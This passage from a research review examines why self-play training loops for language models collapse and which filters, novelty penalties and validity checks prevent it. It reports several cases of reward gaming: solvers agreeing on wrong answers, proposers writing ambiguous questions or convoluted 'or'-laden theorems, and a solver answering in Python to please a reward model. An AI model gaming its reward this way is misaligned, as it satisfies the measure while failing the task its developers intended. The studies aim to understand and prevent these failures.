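On Python, performance depended almost entirely on the filter. Every version fell almost to zero without it, but with it, even a solver that never saw a correct output performed nearly as well as one that always did.

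The unfiltered versions failed for different reasons. Intrinsic solvers learned to give consistent answers regardless of what the program did, and within about 200 steps their agreement was almost perfect and their accuracy almost zero. Bad tasks earned more agreement reward than good ones, so the reward did not limit their influence. Grounded solvers failed because the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depends on chance or side effects. The "correct" answer is then whatever the program happened to print on one run, from which a solver can learn little.

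The tiny language has no such programs, and there the grounded solvers didn't collapse without a filter. They stayed near their starting accuracy, while the intrinsic solvers fell well below it. So a filter isn't needed to avoid collapse if the environment rules out ambiguous tasks and the reward is correct. The filter's benefit is also less certain in this language, because a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 on a test of 150 problems is only about ten more correct answers.

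Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their Python results support this, but the filter is itself an outside check because it runs every program, which a model alone couldn't do. The results show that a loop can work without correct answers if something reliable vets the questions. Vetting may be much harder where no program can do it.

### A better-informed proposer

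Counterintuitively, with the filter off and an intrinsic solver, the Python loop collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs than when it used claimed ones. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, and that attempts at clean programs are easier to bring into agreement. The solver therefore reaches perfect agreement sooner, although its answers are no more likely to be correct.

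The effect may not be general. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differed only in how fast they got there. In the tiny language, the loop with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other.

### How leaky can the filter be?

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the invalid programs through, using intrinsic rewards for both roles. Test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668 when 5% got through and to 0.651 at 20%, but at 40% it was 0.004. The problem appeared much earlier in the training data, where letting through just 5% widened the gap between agreement and accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. An average over several kinds of test problem hid the collapse, since at 40% that average was still slightly above its starting value.

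In a second experiment, Pu and colleagues trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then began letting in 5% of invalid programs. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict filter. It is unclear why a leak that starts later should do more harm, but the two results together suggest that a 5% leak is not reliably safe.

Part of the difficulty is that the share of invalid programs in the pool depends on the proposer as well as on the filter's leak rate. If half of the proposer's programs are invalid and the filter lets through 5% of those, about 5% of the accepted programs are invalid. If 90% are invalid, the same leak rate makes that share 31%. A filter that is good enough at the start of training can therefore become inadequate as the proposer gets worse.

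### Proposers that repeat themselves

R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, shows how a proposer gets worse. The proposer writes maths questions, and no program checks the answers, so the system treats the solver's majority vote as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree, which is meant to pick out questions at the edge of the solver's ability. The system also penalises questions that share too many words with others in the same batch, a rule intended to keep them varied.

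Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, blame R-Zero's decline on too narrow a range of questions. R-Zero's penalty for similar questions compares them only within a batch, so the proposer can reuse last round's questions. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from the same puzzle about cars and wheels. As R-Zero trained, the share of questions that a language model judged to repeat earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even while the penalty fell.

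R-Diverse therefore stores every question that has passed its difficulty filter. It translates each new question into a short program that would solve it, and penalizes the proposer if that program resembles those of the stored questions. With R-Diverse, the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 52.6 over five rounds. With R-Zero, the score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Removing the stored questions lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and comparing questions by their words instead of their programs lowered it by 2.1.

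*OCNR* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis. It trains a detector on the problems a solver has practised, using the solver's internal representations, and penalizes the proposer for problems the detector recognizes. The paper reports that this *one-class novelty reward* reduces the decline on maths and coding over repeated rounds.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller benefits from both methods. It ran them alongside R-Zero for five rounds and compared each method's best round. R-Zero scored 49.1, OCNR 49.6 and R-Diverse 49.8. This comparison does not show how well each method keeps its gains, which is the main thing OCNR and R-Diverse are meant to improve, but it suggests that novelty alone adds little to the peak score.

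### Questions with no answer

*Questioning the Questions* found a second problem in the same R-Zero loop. In the first round, 76.5% of a sample of its questions were valid. By the fifth, only 39.5% were, and the rest had missing conditions, contradictions or unclear definitions. Meanwhile, the questions became more repetitive, with the five most common types growing from 17% to 69% of the training data.

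The reward for half-agreement helps explain both. For example, the question "What is the area of a triangle with sides 5 and 8?" has no single answer. Some of the solver's attempts assume a right angle between the two sides and answer 20, while others assume something else. The answers split, just as they would on a hard but valid question, so the proposer earns a high reward. Training then makes questions like this more common.

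R-Zero's filter made things worse. It keeps questions on which the solver partly agrees, and in the fifth round only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid. The repetition penalty was also weak because it depends on the size of each group of similarly worded questions. In one sample, the most common type of question was spread over 22 such groups. If a type makes up 44% of a batch but is split evenly across 22 groups, each question is penalized as though its type made up 2%.

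Invalid questions harm training. In one experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol repaired the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273 from R-Zero. A model trained on the repaired set reached an average maths score of 49.9, while the same model trained on the original set reached 46.5.

Their own method, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. A frozen copy of the base model then compares each new question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any of them is the same type. Over ten rounds, R-Quest raised the maths score from 46.2 to 51.9, while R-Zero lowered it to 34.6. By then, R-Zero's majority vote gave the right answer to only 2% of its valid questions, so the solver was training mostly on wrong answers even when the questions were valid.

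Invalid questions did more lasting damage to R-Quest than repeated ones. It collapsed in the later rounds without the check for validity, but declined only slightly without the check for repetition and stayed above the base model.

### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can also pass every check and still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean, so a wrong proof could never be rewarded. They wanted to solve a fixed set of about 3,300 theorems, and the proposer wrote easier theorems related to the ones the solver hadn't yet proved. The proposer received more reward for theorems that the solver proved only occasionally.

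In a long run, the proposer found an easy way to make theorems difficult, which was to give them long, convoluted conclusions, most of them strings of alternatives joined by "or". These rose to over 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The solver got far more theorems to practise on but made less progress on the targets.

Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide that scores each proposed theorem for relevance and simplicity, which kept the proposals close to the style of the targets. The projected share of targets that the solver would eventually prove rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given that their estimates vary by about 1.1 points. Connecting proposals to the targets mattered more, since a proposer that never saw the targets and had no guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

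Tasks can degenerate further when rewards are looser. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model write instructions that the same model, acting as solver, would answer badly according to a reward model. Some runs ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the solver answered most requests in Python because the reward model gave those answers higher scores. Adding a score for the quality of the whole exchange let training continue without this breakdown.

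### Does distance cause collapse?

A collapsed model is usually far from its base model, but the distance could be a result of the collapse as easily as its cause. In the majority-vote experiments, KL divergence jumped at the same time as accuracy fell. A model that gives one answer to every problem is bound to be far from where it started, so the collapse alone could explain the jump.

A penalty on distance helps in some cases, but it isn't enough by itself. Kuba and colleagues credit theirs with stopping the proposer from writing meaningless strings. All seven versions of the loop in *Survive or Collapse* had the same KL penalty, and on Python only the filter separated the versions that learned from those that collapsed.

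Distance from the base model is also a poor measure of variety. Suppose a proposer ends up writing only one type of question, which the base model wrote 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is at least 4.6 nats, yet its questions are all alike. A loop like R-Zero can suffer from too little novelty and too many bad tasks at once when the proposer leaves its usual questions for a small group of strange ones that earn high rewards, and keeps writing those.

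A model that stays close to its own outputs can also run out of useful tasks. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that the proposer in an earlier system, Absolute Zero, tended to write trivial programs that return their own input. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's tasks contain something the model hasn't learned but can learn. Even the best-filtered loops in *Survive or Collapse* ran short of such tasks. Learning was fast for about 160 steps, slowed as the solver reused old tasks, and stopped after about 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the pool.

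Freezing the proposer keeps it from drifting but causes this shortage. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's outputs lost variety more slowly with a frozen proposer. In the theorem-proving experiments, however, the solver soon mastered what a frozen proposer could offer, and it did worse than with a proposer that kept learning, even one without a guide. The solver can cause a shortage too. When Bailey and colleagues used a training method that made the solver's proofs nearly identical, the solver proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning.

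Pushing a proposer toward new tasks therefore helps only if something else removes the bad ones, because it is easy to produce new nonsense. R-Quest rewards difficulty only when a question passes both of its checks. Too much novelty can also hurt. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the maths scores. The researchers suspect that the stricter rule was rejecting harder versions of familiar problems, which may be what a solver needs next.
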